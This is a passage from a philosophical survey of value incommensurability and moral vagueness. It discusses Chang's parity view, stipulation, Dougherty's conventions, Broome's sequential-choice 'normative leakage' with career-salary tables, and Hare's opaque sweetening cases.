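Dougherty uses the contrast to question whether undecided conventions fully explain moral vagueness. The contrast supports Chang to the extent that deciding how to use words does not answer a question about value. She can fairly say that a purely linguistic account misses something about the choice between banking and design.

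But the contrast also undermines Chang's first step. The question about the foetus is about where to draw a line in a gradual series, which is where Chang thinks vagueness is most plausible. In her example, someone adds Chanel No. 5 drop by drop to a pile of excrement, and it is vague when the pile stops smelling disgusting. If it is equally vague when destroying a foetus becomes wrong, then by her first step a stipulation should settle that question too, but it plainly does not. So at least one vague question leaves a remainder, and the remainder in the comparison of careers is no longer evidence that the comparison is not vague.

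Chang could deny that the question about the foetus is vague. But if stipulation cannot settle moral questions, her view seems to imply that there is no moral vagueness at all, as Zeller (2025) points out in *Against Metaphysics by Fiat*. This is hard to accept in the case of the thirteen strangers, where adding strangers one at a time produces an ordinary sorites series. Chang also says that she does not deny that there is vagueness about value.

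Chang might say instead that a stipulation settles whether the act is "permissible" and leaves open only what to do. But if someone can settle what is permissible and be no closer to knowing what they may do, "permissible" has lost its usual connection with action. A defender of vagueness could also say the same about the careers. Stipulating that banking is "better" would settle whether it is "better" and leave open only which career to choose. On either reply, Chang has not found a difference between the foetus and the careers.

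Constantinescu suggested that hard comparisons leave a remainder because they are about value, not because they lack vagueness. Chang objects that defenders of this suggestion need to explain why value should make the difference. She also asks what vagueness is supposed to explain if sharpening the question gets nobody any closer to an answer.

Dougherty's contrast goes some way towards meeting the first objection. People use "red" mainly to describe things, so once they have fully described the patch, they have little further use for the word. They use "permissible" and "better" to decide how to act, and they still have to decide after fully describing the options. The second objection is misplaced because vagueness was meant to explain why none of the three standard relations definitely holds and why a small pay rise does not settle the comparison. It can explain both without giving anyone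 a way to choose.

The finger paintings are a harder case for this answer, since the teacher has little to decide except what to say. Perhaps judgements of beauty guide what people admire, as judgements of permissibility guide what they do. But if the teacher has studied both paintings closely and accepts that there is no definite answer about which is more beautiful, it is hard to say what more she could want to know.

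### Whether stipulation settles ordinary vagueness

Other critics reject the first step even for words like "bald". In *Vague Disagreements*, Magnell (2024) argues that defenders of the vagueness view need not accept that stipulation can always resolve vagueness. This seems right about supervaluation, which is a theory of when vague statements are definitely true. Someone can accept the theory without thinking that she may pick one sharpening and treat its verdicts as the truth. Magnell also appeals to simplicity, much as Elson does.

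Zeller argues that stipulation cannot even settle whether a borderline bald man is bald. In his example, someone has a job sorting people into "bald" and "not bald", and must go only by whether they really are bald. Herbert, a borderline case, resembles men who are clearly bald, which is a reason to count him as bald, but he also resembles men who are clearly not bald, which is a reason not to. On Zeller's reading of Chang, a question is intrinsically resolved only if the facts about Herbert and the word "bald" give a conclusive reason for one answer. The sorter's stipulation would have to supply that reason, but Herbert's resemblance to the group the sorter didn't choose would still count against it.

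Zeller contrasts Herbert with a ball that lands exactly on the goal line in a game whose rules do not cover this. An official with authority over the rules can declare it a goal. Someone without that authority who has to classify the shot might also be free to decide, because there is no reason to classify it either way. Herbert's case differs because there are reasons on both sides.

Suppose the sorter tries to change what "bald" means by declaring that a man is bald if he has fewer than 1,002 hairs. Herbert has 1,001, so he is bald under her definition. But she has no authority over the English language, and she has answered a different question from the one she started with.

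Chang could reply that she never asked for conclusive reasons. Her definition of resolution allows the concept behind a word to change as long as the word stays the same. But if that is enough to resolve a question, someone could also resolve the comparison between banking and design by adopting a more precise concept of "better", and the difference between the two cases would disappear again.

Zeller cites experiments on colour as evidence that people treat resemblance as a reason. For example, if thirty patches change gradually from orange to yellow, people who start at the orange end may begin to call the patches yellow at number 15. People who start at the yellow end may stop calling them yellow as early as number 21. Patch 18 is then yellow only to the people who started at the orange end. Diana Raffman also found that when she reversed the order just after people had switched labels,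 they tended to keep the new label, even for patches to which they had just given the old one.

According to Zeller, the order makes different resemblances stand out, and people reasonably respond to them. The experiments do suggest that people judge by resemblance. But we would also expect opposite verdicts on the same patch if either verdict were acceptable, which is close to what Chang believes about borderline cases.

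Another of Zeller's arguments does not depend on experiments. If Herbert is more like men who are not bald, a stipulation that he is bald would have to outweigh the stronger reason. Chang might therefore limit her claim to cases where the reasons are evenly balanced. But suppose Herbert and Harry are both such cases, and someone stipulates that Herbert is not bald but says nothing about Harry. The reasons still seem as evenly balanced for Herbert as for Harry. It would be strange if the stipulation settled whether Herbert is bald while the same question about Harry remained open.

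If Zeller is right, stipulation leaves a remainder in every borderline case, so a remainder doesn't show that a comparison isn't vague. People care much more about the remainder when choosing a career than about whether Herbert is bald. But Dougherty's contrast already explains this, because people need to choose a career and rarely need to decide whether someone is bald.

### Vagueness in the world

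Some philosophers take the contrast between "red" and "permissible" to suggest that moral vagueness is not a feature of language. In the handbook chapter, Dougherty credits Miriam Schoenfield with an example in which someone is agonising over an act that seems borderline wrong. A linguistic anthropologist tells her that, on closer study, her community's conventions definitely apply the word "wrong" to the act. It seems odd that this should settle what she ought to do. A related worry concerns disagreement between communities. People in a community with slightly different conventions could have a real moral disagreement with her, but if conventions fix what moral words refer to, the two sides may only be talking about different things.

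Schoenfield (2016) concludes in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* that moral vagueness is in the world itself. On this view, even someone who knew everything and spoke a perfectly precise language would find it unsettled whether a person may save a friend instead of thirteen strangers.

A defender of the linguistic account could reply that the anthropologist's discovery is impossible, because if "wrong" is vague, no convention settles the borderline cases. This reply rules out the strange example, but the person deciding is no better off if she learns that no convention settles the matter. Wen still thinks that a semantic account can work, and has proposed one meant to be compatible with a minimal form of moral realism and to explain people's intuitions about vague moral statements.

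Chang cites Schoenfield to support her claim that a hard comparison is not a question about what to *call* better. But Schoenfield's argument is about vague questions. If their vagueness is in the world, a stipulation changes how people talk but leaves the moral question just as unsettled, and that unsettled question is a remainder. The argument therefore helps Chang's opponents more than it helps Chang.

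Chang believes that stipulation can settle a question even if the vagueness is in the world. On one theory of such vagueness, there are several fully precise ways the world could be, and it is unsettled which of them is actual. Chang suggests that a person can stipulate which one is actual, and she quotes Williams's description of resolving such vagueness by making a judgement call "randomly and groundlessly". A person can make such a judgement and act on it, but deciding to treat one possibility as actual does not make it actual, any more than deciding to treat banking as the better career makes it better.

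The position has its own difficulty. Until recently, most philosophers dismissed the idea of vagueness in the world as incoherent. It now has serious defenders, but philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense.

### Promises, consent and conventions

There are ways to deal with a vague moral question besides arbitrary stipulation. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, imagines a neighbourhood with no rules about noisy parties. Noise is definitely permissible at 8 p.m. and definitely impermissible at 3 a.m., but a party that stays noisy until 11.30 p.m. is a borderline case.

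The host could pick an arbitrary time to stop, but Dougherty thinks arbitrary choices are less acceptable when they affect other people. The host cannot give the neighbours a reason for choosing that time over an earlier one. The neighbours may also suspect that the choice is biased, and so may the host, who enjoys the party while they lose sleep. This may be why people often prefer to toss a coin, which everyone can see is unbiased.

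The problem continues after the party, when neither full guilt nor a completely clear conscience seems appropriate for the host. Dougherty compares the host to a driver who feels a bump in the road and wonders whether it was a neighbour's pet. The neighbours' attitude is similarly somewhere between resentment and acceptance. Even very conscientious people cannot avoid these attitudes, which gives them a reason to remove the vagueness if they can.

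Dougherty's solution depends on people's ordinary powers to take on obligations, for example by promising, and to release others from obligations owed to them. Suppose all the residents agree that parties may be noisy until midnight and no later. A party that is noisy until 11.30 is then definitely permissible, because the residents have given up their claims against it. Continuing after midnight is definitely wrong, because every resident has agreed not to.

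The neighbours can reach the same result without a meeting. Suppose Jones happens to end a party at midnight, Smith copies Jones the following week, and soon everybody does the same. If the neighbours only tolerate this grudgingly, the moral position does not change. But they may come to accept midnight as the customary finishing time, and to think it inappropriate to resent anyone whose party lasts until then. Once everyone knows that everyone accepts this, Dougherty argues, they have made the same commitments as they would have made by voting.

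Chang counts a convention as an *extrinsic* way of resolving vagueness, and by her definition it is one. The neighbours' agreement changes what they owe one another, but it does not reveal whether 11.30 was too late before they made it. They no longer need to answer that question to know what they may do. The time may still be arbitrary, since Jones had no special reason to stop at midnight, but the neighbours have a non-arbitrary reason to keep to it because they have accepted it.

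This solution has several limits. An agreement binds only the community that makes it. Dougherty doubts that an unjust convention can remove vagueness, and thinks members of an oppressed group do not normally give up their claims by accepting the customs that oppress them. A majority cannot give up a minority's claims either, unless the minority accepts majority decisions on such matters. Silence can count as agreement only if people could have objected without much hardship.

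The method can make more acts permissible only where the vagueness comes from claims that people can give up. Nobody can waive a claim on behalf of a foetus that is a borderline case of a person. A community could promise not to end pregnancies after a certain stage, which would make doing so definitely wrong, but this would take away a freedom that many women value. It could not make abortion definitely permissible at a stage where its permissibility is borderline, though it could agree not to punish anyone for it.

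The thirteen strangers do have claims of their own, but a promise to the friend would not remove them. The strangers themselves would have to release the rescuer. Suppose they and the rescuer belong to a climbing club whose members have agreed that each may save their own partner first. On Dougherty's account, this agreement could make saving the friend definitely permissible. But he thinks it is much harder, and perhaps impossible, to give up claims over one's own body permanently, so a climber in danger might be entitled to withdraw from the agreement.

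Someone choosing between the secure career at 70,000 and career A may not have anyone's claims to consider. If she promised her family that she would take the secure career, she would have a new reason to take it, but it would still be vague whether that career is better.

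## Two permissible-looking choices that lead to a worse result

Neither the secure career at 70,000 nor career A is definitely better than the other, so it seems that someone who has to choose between them may take either. One such choice looks harmless, but two can leave her with something definitely worse than she could have had. Chang calls this *normative leakage*. Broome thinks that it always involves a mistake and that the vagueness view explains the mistake best. Chang thinks that it need not involve a mistake.

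### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Broome adds a second day to the story. On the first day the student could leave by a reasonably safe route, but he stays. By the next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one.

The student doesn't seem to choose the worse option either time. But leaving by the dangerous route is definitely worse than leaving by the safe one. If he could have chosen among all three options at once, he definitely ought not to have chosen the dangerous route.

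Whether the student has done anything wrong depends on how betterness is related to permissibility. Broome considers only choices between two options in which betterness fully determines what a person ought to do. He assumes that in such a choice she ought to choose an option if and only if it is better than the other, so she may choose an option if and only if the other is not better. To make this plausible in the student's case, Broome counts everything relevant towards how good the options are, perhaps including national honour and a son's duties to his mother. Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* starts from a similar premise, that we ought to choose the best option if there is one.

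Broome's test is more lenient than the standard one, which requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. If the student's options are hard incommensurate, neither passes the standard test, but both pass Broome's. The two tests give the same result whenever one option is better or the two are equally good, which is the case on any sharpening without a gap.

### Hard incommensurateness and three kinds of protection

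The career example can have the same structure. On Monday, someone chooses A over the secure career at 72,000. On Tuesday, she switches to the secure career, which now pays 68,000. She ends up with 4,000 a year less than she could have had for the same job.

Suppose that A and the secure career are hard incommensurate at every salary from 60,000 to 80,000. Then the secure career at 72,000 is definitely not better than A, so on Monday it is definitely permissible for her to choose A. A is also definitely not better than the secure career at 68,000, so on Tuesday it is definitely permissible for her to give up A for it. Broome's test compares only the options available at the time, so it does not compare the 72,000 she turned down on Monday with the 68,000 she accepts on Tuesday, a loss of 4,000.

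Broome considers whether her intentions might also protect her from the loss. People tend to stick to what they have decided, so if she chose A on Monday, she will probably still intend to pursue it on Tuesday and will turn down the new offer. Broome once thought this protection was only psychological, but he later concluded that it is also irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it. If she does reconsider, however, she may rationally change her mind, and she would still lose 4,000.

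Commitments could offer stronger protection. Chang believes that people can create reasons for themselves by *committing* to something, which means putting themselves behind it by an act of will. If the person commits on Monday to the travel that A offers, A may become better for her than the secure career at 72,000. A would then also be better than the secure career at 68,000, so switching on Tuesday would be a mistake.

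But she can *drift* into A without committing to anything. In Chang's sense, drifting means choosing A intentionally, for reasons that already favour it, without creating new ones. If she drifts into A on Monday, she has no more reason to keep it on Tuesday than she had before.

Broome adds that commitments may be just as hard to weigh as other values. Unless a person devotes herself completely to a single value, she can still face incommensurate options however many commitments she makes. It is also implausible that she must commit to an option before she can rationally choose it. Buridan's ass starved between two equally attractive bales of hay because it had no reason to prefer either, and Broome calls this a failure of the ass's rationality, not a result of it.

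### Preferences without cycles

Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, offers another kind of protection, based on his permissible preference orderings. In the career example, these orderings differ in the salary at which a person switches to preferring the secure career.

Someone who prefers A to the secure career at 72,000 has a switching point above 72,000, while someone who prefers the secure career at 68,000 to A has one below 68,000. Each preference is permissible, but no permissible ordering contains both. Everyone must also prefer the secure career at 72,000 to the same career at 68,000, so the three preferences together would form a cycle. If she chose according to her preferences, and they have not changed since Monday, she has made a mistake.

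This solution needs an explanation of why permissible preferences cannot be cyclic. Rabinowicz cannot answer that betterness has no cycles, because he explains betterness in terms of permissible preferences.

He can appeal to the *money-pump argument*, which he accepts. In a simple version, someone prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. She starts with X, swaps it for Y, and then swaps Y for Z. She ends up with Z, although she prefers X, which she had at the start. Acting on permissible preferences is presumably permissible, so, according to the argument, her preferences were not permissible.

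Broome does not dispute this argument's validity, but he denies that it explains the student's mistake. Its objection to cyclic preferences is that they can lead to an avoidable loss. But the student has already suffered such a loss, and we still need to know what he did wrong in bringing it about.

Rabinowicz also has an explanation that does not depend on losses. He now understands preferring one thing to another as favouring it *more*. Nobody can favour X more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X, so nobody can have cyclic preferences at any one time. The person choosing between careers therefore never had them. Either she chose against her preferences, which would be a kind of accident, or she changed them between Monday and Tuesday. Broome assumes that she is careful, so she must have changed them. As with intentions, changing a preference without thinking may be irrational, but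 changing it after thinking again does not seem to be.

Philosophers also dispute whether preferences suit this purpose. Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, discusses the objection that preferring A to B involves judging A to be better. If so, anyone who prefers one of two options on a par makes a false judgement, and it would be strange for a permissible preference to require that. Rossi argues that Rabinowicz's three responses to the objection fail.

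### Vague betterness and the pair of choices

Now suppose the comparison is vague and any figure between 60,000 and 80,000 is an acceptable threshold. If the threshold is below 72,000, the secure career at 72,000 was better than A, so it was wrong to choose A on Monday. If the threshold is above 68,000, A was better on Tuesday, so it was wrong to give it up.

| Threshold | Choosing A over the secure career at 72,000 | Choosing the secure career at 68,000 over A |
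|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | wrong | permissible |
| 70,000 | wrong | wrong |
| 75,000 | permissible | wrong |

Every threshold is below 72,000, above 68,000, or both. So at least one of her choices was wrong on every threshold, and by supervaluation she definitely did something wrong. But neither choice is wrong on every threshold, so neither is definitely wrong. Broome concludes that, on the vagueness view, the pair of choices contains a mistake even though there is usually no answer to which choice was the mistake. An epistemicist would say that there is an answer but nobody can know it.

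The conclusion depends on how wide the gaps can be. If some sharpening has a gap from 66,000 to 74,000, neither choice was wrong on that sharpening, so it is no longer definite that she made a mistake. To conclude that every loss of 4,000 involves a mistake, Broome needs every gap to be narrower than 4,000, and to conclude the same about every loss, however small, he needs there to be no gaps. He has some evidence against gaps but has not proved that there are none.

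#### One choice under vagueness

If the person faces only Monday's choice, neither option is definitely permissible, although on every threshold at least one of them is permissible. Broome says nothing further about this case. Elson, who also holds the vagueness view, recommends choosing arbitrarily.

Elson describes two people choosing who gets the last place at a college. One applicant has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. In one version, their instructions are to admit the best candidates. In the other, they must admit the candidate with higher scores unless that candidate has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, and it is vague whether the difference is substantial. The first version requires a value judgement, while the second only requires them to apply a vague rule. Elson thinks that in both versions the instructions don't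 settle whom to admit, and they have to pick someone.

This is sensible advice, but it does not make either option definitely permissible. Elson assumes that an option is permissible if and only if it is at least as good as the others, and it is borderline whether either option meets this condition. So when he says a person may choose arbitrarily, he can mean only that neither choice would definitely be a mistake.

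#### How wrong each choice was

Broome also thinks vagueness makes permissibility a matter of degree. The higher the secure career's salary, the more permissible it is to choose that career and the less permissible to choose A. The person should therefore be more inclined to choose A on Tuesday than she was on Monday. Broome thinks a hard zone has no such degrees of permissibility. Even if permissible preference orderings can supply them, both of her choices would still be definitely permissible in a hard zone.

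Broome also suggests that most of the wrong may lie in one of the two choices. Suppose the secure career pays 79,000 on Monday and 75,000 on Tuesday. Choosing A on Monday is wrong on every threshold below 79,000, which is 95% of the range, while giving A up on Tuesday is wrong on every threshold above 75,000, which is 25% of the range. So the first choice looks much worse.

But these percentages give equal weight to equal stretches of the range, while supervaluation requires only a set of acceptable thresholds, without weights. Someone who gave most of the weight to thresholds above 79,000 would conclude that Tuesday's choice was worse.

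Broome's rule of greatervaluation also ranks neither choice above the other, because thresholds below 75,000 make only Monday's choice wrong and thresholds above 79,000 make only Tuesday's wrong.

The rule does support the more modest claim that choosing A is more permissible on Tuesday than on Monday. On Monday, choosing A over the secure career at 79,000 is permissible only on thresholds of 79,000 or more. On Tuesday, choosing it over the secure career at 75,000 is permissible on all of those thresholds and on some lower ones. This gives Broome the difference in inclination that he wanted, but he would need a weighting of sharpenings to say how much of the wrong belongs to each choice.

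### Whether the first choice binds the second

By Tuesday, the person has already turned down the secure career at 72,000. If she now takes it at 68,000, it will be definite that she has made at least one mistake. In an unpublished paper that Broome discusses, Elson argues that she therefore ought to keep A:

1. She ought to avoid at least one of two things: choosing A over the secure career at 72,000, and choosing the secure career at 68,000 over A.
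2. This is equivalent to saying that she ought to bring it about that, if she makes the first choice, she does not make the second.
3. On Tuesday the first choice is irrevocable, so it is now necessary that she has made it.
4. If someone ought to make it the case that if X then Y, and X is necessary, then she ought to make it the case that Y. Broome calls this rule *necessary detachment*.
5. She therefore ought not to choose the secure career at 68,000 over A.

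The first premise does not follow from Broome's test. The test implies that she either ought not to make the first choice or ought not to make the second, whereas the premise is a single requirement not to make both. Broome accepts the premise for the sake of argument and finds the rule in step 4 hard to reject. He objects that the premise may stop being true once she has made the first choice.

He shows this with a case in which nothing is borderline. Suppose the secure career pays 90,000 on Monday and 86,000 on Tuesday, and is definitely better than A both times. If the original case involved a requirement not to make both choices, this one does too. Now suppose she wrongly chooses A on Monday. If the requirement still held on Tuesday, necessary detachment would imply that she ought not to take the secure career at 86,000. But that career is definitely better than A, so she ought to take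 it and correct her mistake as far as she can. So the requirement must have lapsed.

This example shows that the requirement can lapse, but not that it lapses in the borderline case. Elson might say that it lapses only when the second choice corrects a definite mistake. But on a threshold of 65,000, the secure career at 68,000 is better than A, so by Broome's test she ought to take it on Tuesday. Elson's conclusion is false on that threshold, so it is not definitely true. To defend it, Elson would have to reject Broome's test and hold that what she ought to do on Tuesday can depend on what she chose on Monday, even if the options have not changed.

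Broome also finds his own answer intuitively right. A student who turned down a safe route that was almost definitely better than staying may regret it the next day. Leaving by the dangerous route then lets him reverse his earlier choice, though less safely. If turning down the safe route was the mistake, he can't change that now, and he has no reason to stay at home just to avoid having made a mistake.

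But this weakens Broome's claim to have the better solution. He wanted protection against the bad result, and he rejected intentions and stable preferences because they protect only weakly. On Tuesday the vagueness view offers little more protection, since it gives the person a somewhat stronger inclination towards A but does not definitely forbid her to switch. Its advantage is that, if there are no gaps, it implies that something went wrong.

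Elson is more cautious in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, where he admits he has no convincing theory of such sequences and claims no decisive advantage for the vagueness view. But he notes that similar sequences occur where vagueness is already a natural explanation. One example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who is paid to accept a series of increases in pain, each too small to notice, and ends up in agony that no amount of money could make worthwhile.

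### Chang's defence of leakage

Chang agrees that the vagueness view implies a mistake somewhere in the pair of choices, but she thinks this is a reason to reject the view. She uses what she calls *bridge principles* to connect comparisons with choice. If one option is better in the respect that matters, a person should choose it. If the options are equally good, the person may toss a coin. According to Chang, defenders of vagueness add that in a hard case a person may arbitrarily stipulate that one option is better and then choose it.

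A consistent stipulation would prevent leakage even under this last principle, which might seem to allow it. If the person stipulates on Monday that A is better than the secure career at 72,000, she places the threshold above 72,000, so A is also better than the secure career at 68,000. To switch on Tuesday, she would need a new stipulation that changed the meaning of "better". Chang thinks it would be odd to choose careers by equivocating in this way.

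Chang holds that in hard cases, where two options are on a par, a person may commit to one option or to some feature of it, or may simply drift into one. Someone who drifted into A on Monday may drift into the secure career on Tuesday. She may also commit on Tuesday to the security it offers, which could make the secure career better for her than A even at 68,000. According to Chang, neither would be a mistake. But if she committed to A on Monday, A may now be the better option, in which case she isn't permitted to switch.

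#### Easy World

Chang imagines a world without hard cases to show that such cases *should* allow leakage. In "Easy World", for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good, and people can see at once which is true. Apart from ties, there is always a best career, a best place to live and a best person to marry. People only have to recognise what they have most reason to do and then do it. "Challenging World" is the same except that people have to work hard to discover the answers. Even there, they never decide for themselves what they have most reason to do.

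Chang thinks both worlds lack something important. In the actual world, reasons sometimes run out, and people can then give their own lives a direction. They can also change that direction later, even if they lose something by doing so. In her words, "the freedom to leak normativity is what hard cases are for".

The thought experiment makes a good case for some freedom of choice, but it is less clear that this must include the freedom to lose value for nothing. The person could have chosen either career on Monday, and she would still have had that freedom if she had to take account of Monday's choice on Tuesday. Chang can answer that opportunities often get worse while people try something else, so someone who could never switch to an option that had got worse would often be stuck with her first choice. This is true, but many real changes of direction have another explanation. Someone who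 tries a career may learn that she dislikes it, or her interests may change. The new career may then be definitely better for her, and even Broome would think that she ought to switch.

The example also gives no special support to parity. If the careers were incomparable, reasons would fail to settle the choice, just as they do when options are on a par. Someone who thinks that the actual world resembles Challenging World, apart from some vagueness, will not agree that rational life requires more freedom than such a world allows. On the vagueness view, too, people can change direction without definitely making a mistake at the time.

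Chang replies that there is always a mistake somewhere, however Broome distributes the wrong between the two choices. She is right, and Broome regards this as a merit of his view. Suppose the person knew on Monday what Tuesday's offer would be, and planned to choose A first and then the secure career at 68,000. If all that matters is the career she ends up with, this plan is definitely worse than taking the secure career at 72,000 on Monday. Chang's principle that one should choose the better option rules the plan out. Chang and Broome therefore disagree less than it seems, because Chang has to defend only someone who did not plan to switch and later changed her mind.

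#### Chang's earlier view

In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang reached the opposite verdict. She held that someone who has chosen A over the secure career at 72,000 may not then choose the secure career at 68,000 over A on Tuesday, although she could have chosen either if Tuesday's choice had been her only one.

Chang used this to give parity a distinctive role. When two options are equally good, a person may choose either one regardless of her other choices, but when they are on a par, what she may choose depends on her other choices. Elson objects that this restriction is ad hoc unless Chang can argue for it, since no similar restriction applies when one option is better than the other or when they are equally good.

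Chang's later view avoids this objection because an earlier choice restricts a later one only if it involved a commitment that changed how the options compare. But she can then no longer distinguish parity by saying that every choice between options on a par restricts later ones, so parity's distinctive role has to come from the power to commit.

### Whether parity limits the loss

Chang thinks there is a limit to how much value people may leak. At each choice the options must really be on a par, and she says that leaking more than this allows would undermine rational agency. If only the secure career changes, this requirement does limit the loss. Suppose A is on a par with the secure career only when the secure career pays between 60,000 and 80,000. Someone who moves back and forth between them while the secure career's salary falls will lose less than 20,000.

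If both careers get worse in turn, the limit disappears. Neither Chang nor Broome discusses this case, but the result follows from Chang's principle and one assumption about pay. Suppose A pays 50,000 and is on a par with a secure career that pays between 10,000 and 30,000 more. Assume that this range stays the same when both salaries are lower. Someone who has the secure career at 72,000 could then make the following choices.

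| Choice | Gives up | Takes | Secure career pays more by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | secure career at 72,000 | A at 50,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | A at 50,000 | secure career at 68,000 | 18,000 |
| 3 | secure career at 68,000 | A at 46,000 | 22,000 |
| 4 | A at 46,000 | secure career at 64,000 | 18,000 |

The difference is always 22,000 or 18,000, so the options are on a par every time and Chang's principle allows her to drift from one to the other. After 20 choices she has the secure career at 32,000. This is 40,000 less than she started with, and definitely worse than A at 50,000, which she gave up at the second choice. She could have continued for longer if both salaries had started higher, so there is no upper limit to what she can lose through choices that each satisfy the principle.

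The argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, but it does require that the range of differences not shrink towards zero as the careers get worse. If it did shrink that way, each step would have to be smaller than the last, and the total loss might have a limit. Chang could say that it does, but there is no obvious reason why worse careers should always be easier to compare.

She could instead require the latest option to be on a par with everything the person has given up, but this would rule out all leakage, since the secure career at 68,000 is already worse than the same career at 72,000. A better reply is that switching 20 times undermines a person's agency because she is no longer directing her life. That may well be true, but it is a separate limit on how people may choose over time and does not follow from the options being on a par.

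The vagueness view gives a different result for the same 20 choices. Suppose it is vague how much more the secure career must pay to be as good as A, and any figure from 10,000 to 30,000 is acceptable. Each move to A is wrong if the figure is below 22,000, and each move back is wrong if it is above 18,000. If there are no gaps, at least ten of the choices are wrong on every sharpening. No single choice is definitely wrong, but the number of mistakes grows with the loss.

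The following table compares the views on the original case, in which the person chooses A over the secure career at 72,000 and then chooses the secure career at 68,000 over A.

| View | One choice on its own | The pair of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hard incommensurateness with Broome's test | either option is definitely permissible | no mistake |
| Rabinowicz | it is permissible to prefer either option and choose it | a mistake, unless her preferences changed in between |
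| Chang's earlier view | either option is permissible | the second choice is impermissible because of the first |
| Chang's later view | she may commit to either option or drift into it | no mistake, unless a commitment has made A better |
| Vagueness without gaps, as Broome understands it | neither option is definitely permissible | definitely at least one mistake, but neither choice is definitely wrong |
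| Vagueness, as Elson understands it | she may choose arbitrarily | she ought not to make the second choice once the first is irrevocable |
| Epistemicism | at least one option is permissible, but she cannot know which | at least one mistake, but she cannot know which choice it was |

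## Choosing when the outcomes are also uncertain

In every choice so far, the person knew which career she was choosing. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes a case where she does not know, and where two natural ways of reasoning give different answers.

Suppose one closed box contains a contract for career A and another contains a contract for the secure career at 70,000. A fair coin has decided which contract is in which box. The person sees someone add a pound to the left box, and she may then take either box. Philosophers call such cases *opaque sweetening*, because the pound slightly improves one option and the person cannot see which career it comes with. Hare's version has two unnamed prizes and a dollar in the right box.

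### Reasoning by prospects and by outcomes

An option's *prospect* consists of the outcomes it might have and their probabilities. The left box gives an even chance of A or the secure career, plus a pound either way, and the right box gives the same chances without the pound. If the options are judged by their prospects, she must therefore take the left box.

Hare supports this with a simpler game. There is only one box, a coin toss has determined which contract is in it, and the person may take the box with or without a pound. She must obviously take the pound. But the two options in this game have the same prospects as the left and right boxes. If prospects determine what she may do, she must take the left box in the two-box game.

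If A is in the left box, the outcomes she is choosing between are A plus a pound and the secure career, and the pound does not settle which is better. If the secure career is in the left box, the pound does not settle it either. So whichever way the coin fell, the contents of the left box seem to be no better than the contents of the right. She knows she would have no preference if she could look inside, so it seems she need not have one now.

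Hare developed a decision theory from each line of thought. *Deferentialism* permits a person to defer to the preferences she would have if she were fully informed. *Prospectism* permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent way of completing her preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, report that Hare leans towards prospectism, which they reject.

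The disagreement also matters in ethics. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on Hare's 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* describes a choice between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. On the deferentialist view, someone who would have no preference if she knew who was where may still have none when she does not know.

### The vagueness view

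On the vagueness view, the left box is definitely better if no sharpening has a gap. Let *v* be the values some sharpening gives the outcomes, and let S be the secure career at 70,000.

EV(left) = ½ *v*(A + £1) + ½ *v*(S + £1)

EV(right) = ½ *v*(S) + ½ *v*(A)

EV(left) − EV(right) = ½ [*v*(A + £1) − *v*(A)] + ½ [*v*(S + £1) − *v*(S)] > 0

Both brackets are positive, because on every sharpening a career with an extra pound is better than the same career without it. So the left box has the higher expected value on every sharpening.

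The salary thresholds show where the reasoning by outcomes goes wrong. Suppose for simplicity that value rises evenly with pay and that the pound counts as one unit of pay. If the threshold is 65,000, A is worth as much as the secure career at 65,000. The table gives the value of the left box minus the value of the right box.

| Threshold | If A is in the left box | If the secure career is in the left box | Average |
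|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | −4,999 | +5,001 | +1 |
| 70,000 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 75,000 | +5,001 | −4,999 | +1 |

For each outcome of the coin toss, it is borderline whether the left box has the better contents. But wherever the threshold is, at least one outcome makes the left box better, so it is definitely true that some outcome does. The pair of career choices had the same structure. It was definitely true that at least one of them was a mistake, but not definitely true of either one. Epistemicists can also recommend the left box, because it has the higher expected value wherever the unknown threshold is.

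This result also follows from *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one, so it does not depend on maximising expected value. Many theories that allow caution about risk include this principle.

The result depends on the odds. If A has a 51% chance of being in the left box, the right box is better on low thresholds, and it would take 200 pounds instead of one to make the left box definitely better. Bales and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a fault in prospectism. In the game with one box, the person should take the pound whatever the odds, so Bales and colleagues think our judgement about that game gives prospectism little support. But in that game, taking the pound doesn't change her chance of getting A. With two boxes and unequal odds, her choice of box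 does change that chance, so the borderline comparison between the careers matters.

### What a defender of parity has to add

If the two careers are on a par, the contents of the left box are definitely no better than the contents of the right, whichever way the coin fell. The reasoning by outcomes then starts from a true premise. But parity between the careers does not by itself determine how two gambles on them compare.

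A defender of parity can hold that the person is *required* to take the left box by representing value with a set of functions. One outcome is then better than another if every function ranks it higher, as with Rabinowicz's permissible preference orderings. If the same test applies to expected values, the left box is better, because the inequality above holds for every function.

This test needs more justification on the parity view than on the vagueness view. If value is vague, each function is an acceptable account of how good the careers are. If the careers are on a par, every function is wrong about them, because each ranks one above the other or ranks them as equally good. It is then less clear why the functions' agreement about the boxes should count.

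Chang's idea of commitment gives another possible reason to favour the left box. If the person committed herself to either A or the secure career, and this made that option better for her, the left box would be the better gamble. But Chang allows people to drift without committing, so the possibility of commitment does not show that she must take the left box.

To *excuse* her for taking the right box, a defender of parity needs a principle that gives outcomes priority over prospects.

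### Schoenfield's rule

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, proposes a principle of this kind, called LINK. It applies when only considerations of value are relevant, and it has two parts:

- If someone is rationally certain that one option will bring about greater value than the other, she is required to choose it.
- If she is rationally certain that neither option will bring about greater value than the other, she is not required to choose either.

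LINK conflicts with a rule that Schoenfield calls UNANIMITY. Suppose that only value is at stake and that one option has a higher expected value than another on every pairing of one of the probability functions that represent a person's opinions with one of the value functions that represent the facts about value. Under UNANIMITY, she ought to choose the first option. Schoenfield counts Chang's 2005 article among the works committed to a version of this rule.

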